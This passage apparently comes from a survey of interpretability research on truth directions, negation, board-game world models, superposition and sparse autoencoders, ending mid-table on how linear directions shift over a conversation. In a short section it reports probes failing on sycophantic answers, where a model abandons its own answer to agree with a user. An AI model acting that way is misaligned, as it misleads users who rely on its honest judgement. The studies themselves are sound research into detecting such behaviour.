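Before normalisation, the coordinate along $p$ is the same for every sequence, so it cannot distinguish true sequences from false ones. Normalisation divides it by a smaller number on true sequences than on false ones. A probe that reads only this coordinate can then separate the two groups with a threshold of 0.64.

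No linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones before normalisation, because each activation at that point is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the answer. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any weighted sum of coordinates gives the two true sequences the same average score as the two false ones, so no threshold can separate them.

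The activation's length also affects the next prediction. Suppose "Spain" comes next. The activation has a coordinate of 1/3 along the output vector for "Madrid", whether or not the first statement was true. After a true statement, the activation has length 1.25, so normalisation reduces the score for "Madrid" to 0.27. After a false statement, the length is 1.41 and the score is 0.24, exactly the same as the score for "Paris", which is left over from the first subject. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to its memorised answer after a true statement.

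Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large steps of gradient descent can create this structure in a version of the model without position vectors. The first step stores the answers. Normalisation fixes the vector's total length, so removing other parts of the vector can strengthen an answer. The second step therefore makes $W$ subtract the subject. The third step trains the second answer and removes what the first statement left behind, since this only competes with "Madrid".

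None of the three steps requires false sequences. In the proof, false sequences contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the structure forms even when every sequence is true. In this simplest model, the truth direction is a by-product of removing an irrelevant statement, and the clustering of true statements does not help create it.

### Memorisation first, separation later

In a fuller version, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the token vectors and the attention weights. The model had 512 subjects, 512 possible answers and 256 dimensions, and 99% of its training sequences were true.

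The transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorised answer a probability near 1 even after a false statement. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, when the separation appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign lower probability to its memorised answers after false statements. By then it had been trained on about a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false.

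This order fits how much each step reduces the loss. Memorising the facts reduces it by almost 9 bits per answer, about 100 times as much as tracking truth does, and the model can't distinguish a false answer from the right one until it has memorised the right one. The solvable linear networks also learn the strongest patterns first. Raising the share of true sequences to 99.9% reduced the gain from tracking truth to about 0.01 bits, and the truth direction appeared even later.

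When every sequence was true, no truth direction appeared, contrary to the simpler theory. With trainable attention, the model can more easily handle the irrelevant first statement by ignoring it. The activation at the second subject then contains nothing about the first answer, true or false. The fuller model therefore needs false sequences to form a truth direction, and the co-occurrence hypothesis explains that direction only in the fuller model.

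Normalisation remained essential in the one-layer version of the fuller model, where the probe did no better than chance on activations taken before it. In four of five training runs, the three-layer model separated true from false at the first answer and copied the result to the second subject. In other multi-layer runs, the model used both earlier tokens directly at the second subject, as the one-layer model did.

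### From CounterFact to Llama and Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues next replaced the artificial tokens with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They made false versions by swapping the answer for another of the same type, such as a different language, and paired sentences that were both true or both false. They trained small transformers with several layers on this text, again with 99% of the pairs true. The models first memorised the facts, then developed a truth direction and became less certain after false sentences.

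The architecture and wording were more realistic here, but the researchers still built the clustering of true statements into the data. They also trained each model on only one type of fact, such as where people work. The experiment therefore shows that the phenomenon still occurs with ordinary language, but not that ordinary language causes it or that one direction would work for several types of fact.

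The tests in Llama-3-8B used facts about the languages people speak. The correct last word of a statement was about 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. To steer the model, the researchers added three times the difference in mean activations between true and false statements at layer 11, which partly restored the probability of the correct word after false sentences.

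The first result matches the prediction, but it has other possible explanations. After two wrong answers in a row, the model may continue the text as a list of wrong answers without using any general notion of truth. The steering result is more specific because it shows that a direction separating true from false statements also affects the answers. But Ravfogel and colleagues did not compare this direction with a random one of the same length or with a truth direction estimated from another type of fact. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on a general notion of truth.

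Ravfogel and colleagues did not test the normalisation mechanism in Llama. They looked for it in Pythia-6.9B and found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation. The truth signal instead grew gradually over many layers. They call their toy model a proof of concept and expect that other mechanisms can also produce truth directions.

Researchers can also check the two phases using snapshots from Pythia's training. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and those before the last one were either all true or all false.

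| Training step | Last fact completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe for the context's truth (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases in Pythia, because uncertainty after false context keeps growing once memorisation has levelled off. But the phases overlap almost completely. By step 3,000, the extra uncertainty had reached 42% of its final value and memorisation only 28%. The researchers suggest that new facts keep appearing throughout Pythia's training, so different facts may be in different phases at the same time. Testing this would require tracking individual facts rather than averaging over all of them.

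### Why negation reverses a probe

The toy data contain no negated statements, which have caused most of the problems with truth directions in pretrained models. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to recognise true statements from a language model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that it failed when they inserted "not" into statements. They concluded that the network had learned something that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

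A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" has a correlation of 0.85 with their truth. For the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, because "France" remains a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected probable text would therefore do well on affirmative statements but misclassify many negated ones.

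Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They modelled the activation for a statement on a given topic as

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau q\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $q$ is 1 for plain and −1 for negated ones. The offset from false to true is $2(t_G+t_P)$ for plain statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ works for both, while $t_P$ reverses. A probe that has only seen plain statements learns a mixture of the two.

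The general direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 in an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. The general direction also separated true from false for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or".

Their equation has the same form as the one for shape and colour in the solvable networks, with $t_G$ as the shared part and $t_P$ as the interaction. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the parallelism between the truth offsets of plain and negated statements is again $(1-r)/(1+r)$, where $r$ is now $\lVert t_P\rVert^2/\lVert t_G\rVert^2$.

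*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports measurements that let us apply this formula layer by layer. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. The ratio of 3.8 implies a parallelism of about −0.6, so a probe for plain statements should mistake true for false, and false for true, on most negated ones. Such probes did this between layers 4 and 10, with an AUROC near zero. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explains about a third of the variance, which implies a parallelism of zero. In the middle layers, $t_G$ explains more than $t_P$, and the probes transfer well.

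Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a temporary stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The axes for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite at first, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

The toy mechanism could explain at most the early stage. It compares the stored answer with the observed one, and in "Paris is not in France" the two still match. Without further processing, the signal would be the same as for "Paris is in France", which is how $t_P$ behaves. To get from $t_P$ to $t_G$, a model has to combine the match with the word "not". The theory doesn't cover this step, and the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues didn't have to learn it.

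### How widely a truth direction applies

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes transfer between unrelated subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier that uses the words of a statement but not the model's activations. The classifier's accuracy shows how much a probe could achieve from wording alone.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B model | 70B model |
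|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first row is strong evidence for a general truth direction, because nothing in the wording of number comparisons helps with Spanish vocabulary. In the second row, a classifier that relied only on wording would always be wrong. If it had learned to label sentences starting with "Ninety is larger than" as true, it would also label those starting with "Ninety is smaller than" as true. The smaller model's probe is wrong almost as often, and the larger model's probe does only slightly better than guessing. Training on both kinds of comparison therefore seems to matter as much as the model's size.

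Task difficulty also limits how well probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts, such as which country a city is in, transferred well to negated and joined statements but poorly to counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Training a probe on lists of two cities didn't help much. It reached an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Truth was therefore still linearly readable on the longer lists, but along a different direction. For arithmetic with two or three operations, even probes trained on the task itself did poorly. Tasks with more cities or operations also have longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

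Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked "Is the following correct?" before each factual statement, the truth directions were nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. Yet the same kind of question made probes trained on simple arithmetic transfer to simple facts with an average AUROC of 1.0. Asking the model to judge a statement apparently brings the directions for different subjects closer together.

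*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They failed similarly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie. But one probe trained on all the data together worked on every kind.

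Ying and colleagues infer that general and specialised truth directions both exist. If so, a failed transfer shows only that the probe learned a specialised direction, and the general one may still exist. This is plausible, but as they note, a probe trained on everything could also learn a weighted sum of several specialised directions. Their steering results suggest this. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding specialised directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions on average, while adding the general direction slightly worsened it.

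They could also predict which probes would transfer from the cosine between the probes' directions, as long as they weighted it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2}}.$$

The weighted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts and, unlike the ordinary cosine, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Since the probe trained for those texts is almost always right, another probe that gives similar scores must do well too. The close fit is therefore a good reason to prefer the weighted cosine when comparing probes, but it is only weak evidence about how the model computes truth.

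Post-training changes these directions. Probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The toy model has one kind of fact and one kind of falsehood, so it makes no prediction about these results.

### Othello and Sudoku

Board games avoid the dispute over what counts as truth, because the moves determine the exact position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the Othello network mentioned earlier on lists of moves alone. Linear probes did poorly at distinguishing black pieces from white ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues got better results by labelling each piece "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

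Both codings describe the same board, but only "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task of predicting the next move, because it makes the rules for a legal move the same for both players. If the network adds a vector $v$ for each piece belonging to the player whose turn it is and subtracts $v$ for each of the opponent's, a black piece contributes $v$ on Black's turn and $-v$ on White's. Averaged over both turns, the offset from white to black is zero, so a difference in means does not detect this direction. A change of turn reverses the sign here, as the word "not" does for $t_P$.

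The obvious concept is also wrong in Sudoku, but in a different way. A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid where each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow then trained linear probes on its activations at the point where it had read all the given digits.

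| What the probes predict | Best result |
|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | About 80% |
| Which digits could still go in an empty cell | 100% |
| Whether a row, column or box already contains a digit | 100% |

The last kind of probe suggests how the network organises the board. A digit can go in a cell only if the cell's row, column and box all lack it, so a probe for possible digits can add up three directions, one each for the row, column and box. If those directions are perpendicular and equally long, the probes for two cells should have a cosine of 1/3 when the cells share only one of these, and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost zero for cells that share none.

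Knowing which digits each row, column and box contains doesn't always identify the digit in a cell. Suppose there is a 7 in row 1 at column 5, one in column 1 at row 6, and one in the top-left box at row 2, column 3. The top-left cell's row, column and box all contain a 7, but the cell doesn't. A network that stores only the digits in each row, column and box has enough information to find legal moves, but a linear probe for the contents of cells makes mistakes.

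To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed them so that a digit appeared to be already present in the row, column and box of the cell the network was about to fill. The edit changed the network's first choice in about 99% of cases at the middle layers, but also in at least 95% of cases at the earliest layers, before the row, column and box directions had taken their stable form. The score of the original choice is better evidence, because it fell much further in the middle layers, by up to 25 points compared with 9 to 15 in the first three.

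As with Othello, testing only the obvious concept in Sudoku would have made the model's representation of the board look partly nonlinear, so researchers first have to consider which variables the task requires. Trying many definitions is also risky, since one may succeed by chance or because it is easy to read from the input. The rules of Othello and Sudoku suggest only a few candidates, which researchers can check on new games, but there is no such list for truth in ordinary language. In the early layers of Llama, for example, whether a city and a country belong together may be a better candidate than whether the sentence is true.

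### The level of transfer

Truth directions also appear in pretrained models, where they separate true from false statements across many subjects, though not all. False context lowers the confidence of Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B in facts they have learned, as predicted. Nobody has varied how strongly true statements cluster in a language model's training text, so this proposed cause remains untested outside small models. No test has compared the predicted size of an effect with its size in a pretrained model. The proposed mechanism has the least support, because the only search for it, in Pythia, found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction.

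The Othello and Sudoku studies do not reach any of the four levels because they did not test any predictions in a pretrained language model. They do show that a transformer can learn exact linear representations of a complicated state from sequences alone, and that researchers can find these representations when they know which variables to look for.

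## How many directions fit, and whether the superposition toy model describes language models

The Sudoku network tracks 243 facts such as "row 3 already contains a 7", one for each digit in each row, column and box. A language model must handle far more concepts, including people, places, topics and grammatical forms. Yet its activations have only a few thousand dimensions, and $d$ dimensions allow at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If every concept has its own direction, many of the directions must overlap.

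### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when a network accepts such overlap. Their toy model receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, compresses it to $d$ numbers and tries to restore the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Each feature is usually zero (the features are *sparse*) and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

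The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose both are equally important and each is active with probability $p$. The network could store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average for the second, with an expected error of $p/3-p^2/4$. Or it could give the features the opposite directions +1 and −1. If only one feature is active, ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero, and both values are exactly right. Errors occur only when both features are active and partly cancel, so the expected error is $p^2/3$.

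Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p=0.1$, it reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003. The best solution therefore switches abruptly at $p=4/7$, and Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in trained networks. Without ReLU, the negative output would count as an error, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

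### The pentagon

With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement depended on sparsity. When all features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature has strength 1 and all directions have length 1, the five outputs before bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two small positive ones, but it would also reduce the correct output to 0.69. Longer vectors compensate for this reduction. With length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature of strength 1 produces an output of 1 for itself and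 0 for the other four.

The table shows what happens when a second feature is also active. The letters A to E go around the pentagon.

| Active features, strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both active features disappear and the output contains only B, which was absent. The pentagon therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. Even then, the bias reduces the feature's strength, for example from 0.5 to 0.28. A trained network has to balance this error against interference from neighbours.

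In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such regular shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. They also found that features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones, which seems more relevant to language. They caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

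Superposition also appears under other assumptions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features the same importance and distinguishes networks that store few features without overlap, some features with overlap, or all of them. Superposition may not require training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that if an input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives another sparse sum, with new directions. In their simulations, small random networks with ReLU also preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. So finding superposition in a language model would not show that it arose from the trade-off in the 2022 model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the diagram of when superposition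 occurs as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer.

### Storing a feature and reading it

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many features fit. They treat linear storage and linear readability as separate requirements. Features are stored linearly if the activation is a sum of their directions $a_i$, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Features are linearly readable if each one also has a probe $b_i$ that returns its strength to within an error $\epsilon$, whichever other features are active.

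Suppose there are $n$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error, the number of dimensions needed lies between

$$\text{order }\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{order }k^2\log n .$$

Older results on compressed sensing show that a nonlinear method can recover the features from only about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, where $n$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the number active at once. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear reading but quadruples them for linear reading. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the quadratic growth for linear reading.

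The upper bound has a simple proof. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to their overlap. If every overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ of them add up to less than $\epsilon$. The overlaps between random directions all stay below $\mu$ once there are about $(\log n)/\mu^2$ dimensions, so setting $\mu=\epsilon/k$ gives about $k^2\log n/\epsilon^2$ dimensions. Because $n$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

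For 4,096 dimensions and an error below 0.5, the inequality in their proof guarantees room for the following numbers of features.

| Features active at once | Features that fit |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 4 | about 9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 6 | about 1,200 |

With six active features, the guaranteed number of directions is already below the 4,096 that perpendicular directions provide. But the guarantee covers every combination of active features, including those in which all the overlaps add up in the same direction, and in a typical combination they mostly cancel. With 100 equally strong features active along random directions, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16. A model that tolerates occasional mistakes can therefore have far more features active at once than the table implies.

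The theorems also show that the directions need not be nearly perpendicular. For example, suppose two features in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 0.71. The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both strengths without interference. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another's direction. If all probes and directions have length 1, however, accurate reading requires the directions of different features to be nearly perpendicular.

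These results concern what is possible in one layer. They don't show that training finds such an arrangement, how many features a language model has or how many are active in a typical sentence. They also assume that activations are exact sums of feature directions. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can't read an exponential number of features separately, because it has a limited number of neurons and each computes one weighted sum.

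### Testing the toy model by its loss

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model to predict numerically how a language model's prediction loss falls as its width $d$, the number of dimensions in its activations, increases. In this version, some features are much more frequent than others, and a weight-decay setting controls how much superposition occurs.

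With strong weight decay, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. If the $i$-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/d^{\alpha-1}$. With negative weight decay, which pushes every feature vector towards length 1, the network stores all the features, and the loss comes mainly from their squared overlaps. These overlaps shrink as $1/d$, so the loss does too unless the frequencies are very uneven.

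For words, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so extra width should hardly reduce the loss when there is little superposition. With strong superposition, doubling the width should halve the part of the loss that depends on model size.

Liu, Liu and Gore tested this on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. The average squared cosine between output vectors fell roughly as $1/d$. They then fitted the loss with

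$$L=\frac{C}{d^{\,\gamma}}+L_0,$$

where $L_0$ allows for the uncertainty of language itself and other losses that don't depend on size. The fitted exponent $\gamma$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published relation between loss and parameter count. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of the size-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%.

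The overlap result is weaker evidence than the loss result because an untrained model would pass the same test. Random vectors also have an average squared cosine of about $1/d$, which is close to the minimum for so many vectors. The measurement shows that trained output vectors remain fairly evenly spread, but not that training arranged them to reduce interference.

The loss exponent is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than for weak superposition. But wider models usually also have more layers, and the fit cannot separate the benefit of width from that of depth. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that width and depth should help by similar amounts, because developers choose them to balance their benefits, although they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. They also mention a rival theory, which they consider less applicable to language models, in which loss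 falls as $1/d$ because wider networks average over a larger number of noisy copies of the same computation.

The features in this test are tokens, so the test doesn't show how a middle layer stores concepts such as truth or sentiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains why a comparable measurement is difficult in a middle layer. Researchers can measure superposition exactly in a toy model because they know its features, but nobody has a list of a language model's features.

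### From toy model to search method

Sparse autoencoders try to produce that list. They assume that the toy model is right about activations, namely that each one is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. The autoencoder computes a strength for each candidate direction and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh+b_E),\qquad \hat h=Dz+b_D.$$

The columns of $D$ are the candidate directions, and training minimises

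$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions and keeping their strengths small. Some versions, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

The pentagon shows why sparsity might reveal the right directions. Two perpendicular axes can describe any point in the plane, but most points need both. When an input has only one active feature, one of the pentagon's five directions is enough to describe it, so the sparsity penalty favours those directions.

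The method has produced many directions that people can interpret. Early studies of small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later teams applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The Golden Gate Bridge direction came from this work. Gemma Scope has released ready-made autoencoders for the layers of Gemma 2 (*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, 2026). These results show that some of the directions are meaningful and can steer a model, but they don't show what share of the directions this is true of, or whether the model itself computes with them.

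### Autoencoders on known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations with 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The autoencoders had the right number of candidate directions and the right sparsity. The researchers counted a known direction as found if a candidate had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

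When all features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three types found almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they reconstructed about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in language, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

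An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when most of its directions are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would be even harder, because real features are also correlated. But their artificial data are harder than real activations in one respect, because the features interfere with each other more. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, typical interference is nearly half a feature's strength. For Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active directions, the same calculation gives about a quarter. The failure rates may therefore not apply to language models.

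A similar gap appears in real models when researchers know which concepts to expect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compared autoencoder features with combinations of a word and its grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. Ordinary autoencoders and those trained with these combinations as labels both reconstructed the activations well, but the ordinary ones matched the concepts less closely. The model may divide sentences into different units than the researchers do, so the weaker match is not necessarily a failure.

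### Random transformers and random directions

Heap and colleagues applied the random-weights control used for probes to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active.

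The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for larger models. When the researchers instead gave a trained model fresh random noise for every token, the scores fell to about chance. Without this noise, random layers preserve enough of a word's identity for an autoencoder to find features active on a single word, and such features are very easy to describe.

However, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. They also cite work on chess networks, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

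Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained some autoencoders with every candidate direction fixed at a random value. In others, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The second kind nearly matched ordinary autoencoders, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85% and scoring 0.88 for interpretability compared with 0.90.

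However, calling these directions random is misleading, because the restriction leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, while the cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in size.

The completely fixed directions are a stricter control, and they did worse on two important tests. They explained only 58% of the variance. On a test of changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language, they scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. Fixed directions and ordinary autoencoders both detected a concept from one feature with 70% accuracy. Training still determines which texts activate a feature when its direction is fixed, so the feature can learn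 to respond to a concept while writing to an arbitrary direction.

These controls cast more doubt on the usual scores than on the method, and Korznikov and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Learned directions also outperform random ones outside language. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies vectors computed from satellite data, trained autoencoders left about 8% of the variance in one dataset unexplained, while random directions left nearly half. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that learned directions in an image model gave better reconstruction than random ones while using fewer active features. These results show that training improves the directions, but the tests on artificial data showed that directions can reconstruct well without being the right ones.

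*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same idea to the benchmarks. It tests them on autoencoders with random weights and on a perfect one built from known features. A useful benchmark should give the two clearly different scores.

### Comparison with probes, and between runs

If autoencoders have found the model's own directions, they should also help detect concepts, because a probe restricted to a few of those directions should need fewer labels and work better on new data than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues examined this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which Korznikov and colleagues cite as evidence that autoencoder features generalise poorly across tasks. The result fits AxBench, where ordinary probes detected concepts at least as well as the best autoencoder features chosen with labels. However, an ordinary probe can use any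 direction, so a method that finds its directions without labels would do well just to match it.

A more basic problem is repeatability. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. More training data may not solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that training on 5 million tokens achieved much of the reconstruction quality and other measured behaviour of training on 500 million, but warns that these measures do not guarantee reproducible features.

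Two autoencoder runs may produce different lists of features without either being wrong. If the model has more features than the autoencoder has candidate directions, each run may find a different subset. Runs may also choose different axes in the same plane when a feature occupies a plane, as the circle of months does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes the second view, that subspaces can be stable even when individual features are not. In either case, a researcher can't treat the features from one run as the model's basic units.

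### The level of transfer

Language models have many more tokens, each with its own output vector, than dimensions, and their loss falls with width at close to the rate the superposition toy model predicts. The mechanism remains untested, because no experiment has changed the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed. In the toy model, more superposition gives a lower loss at the same width. A natural first test would be to train otherwise identical language models with different weight decay to vary superposition, and compare their losses.

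The number of concepts a language model can handle makes superposition plausible in its middle layers, but the evidence does not demonstrate it directly. A direct demonstration would require separate, tested directions for more concepts than the layer has dimensions. No one has shown that the toy model's abrupt changes or polygons occur in language models either.

Sparse autoencoders find some interpretable directions that also change a model's output, but it is unknown whether they recover most of the directions a model uses. On artificial data, an autoencoder can miss most of the features even when the activations are exactly the sparse sums that the toy model assumes.

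## Where a fixed direction stops working in pretrained models

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one fixed direction, and researchers usually interpret that direction the same way wherever the feature is active. Probes and steering vectors also rely on a direction keeping its meaning across contexts. Several 2026 studies tested this assumption by estimating a direction in one setting and checking it in another, such as a later point in a conversation or a different subject area.

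### Truth over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a factuality direction in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", completed each one with both "Yes" and "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. A logistic probe then learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. To summarise how well it did on a set of questions, they used the margin

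$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big(\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question contributes 5. A negative margin means that the probe has the answers backwards.

The researchers first trained the probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin on new science questions turned negative, and a direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Normally the right answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe may have learned to detect the expected answer instead of the right one. For the remaining experiments, the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelling the true answers as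 right.

Even the improved probe failed in two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Other models wrote both scripts, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if they were its own. The margin stayed roughly the same for the comparison questions about general facts, but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

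| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness script | Correct after the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
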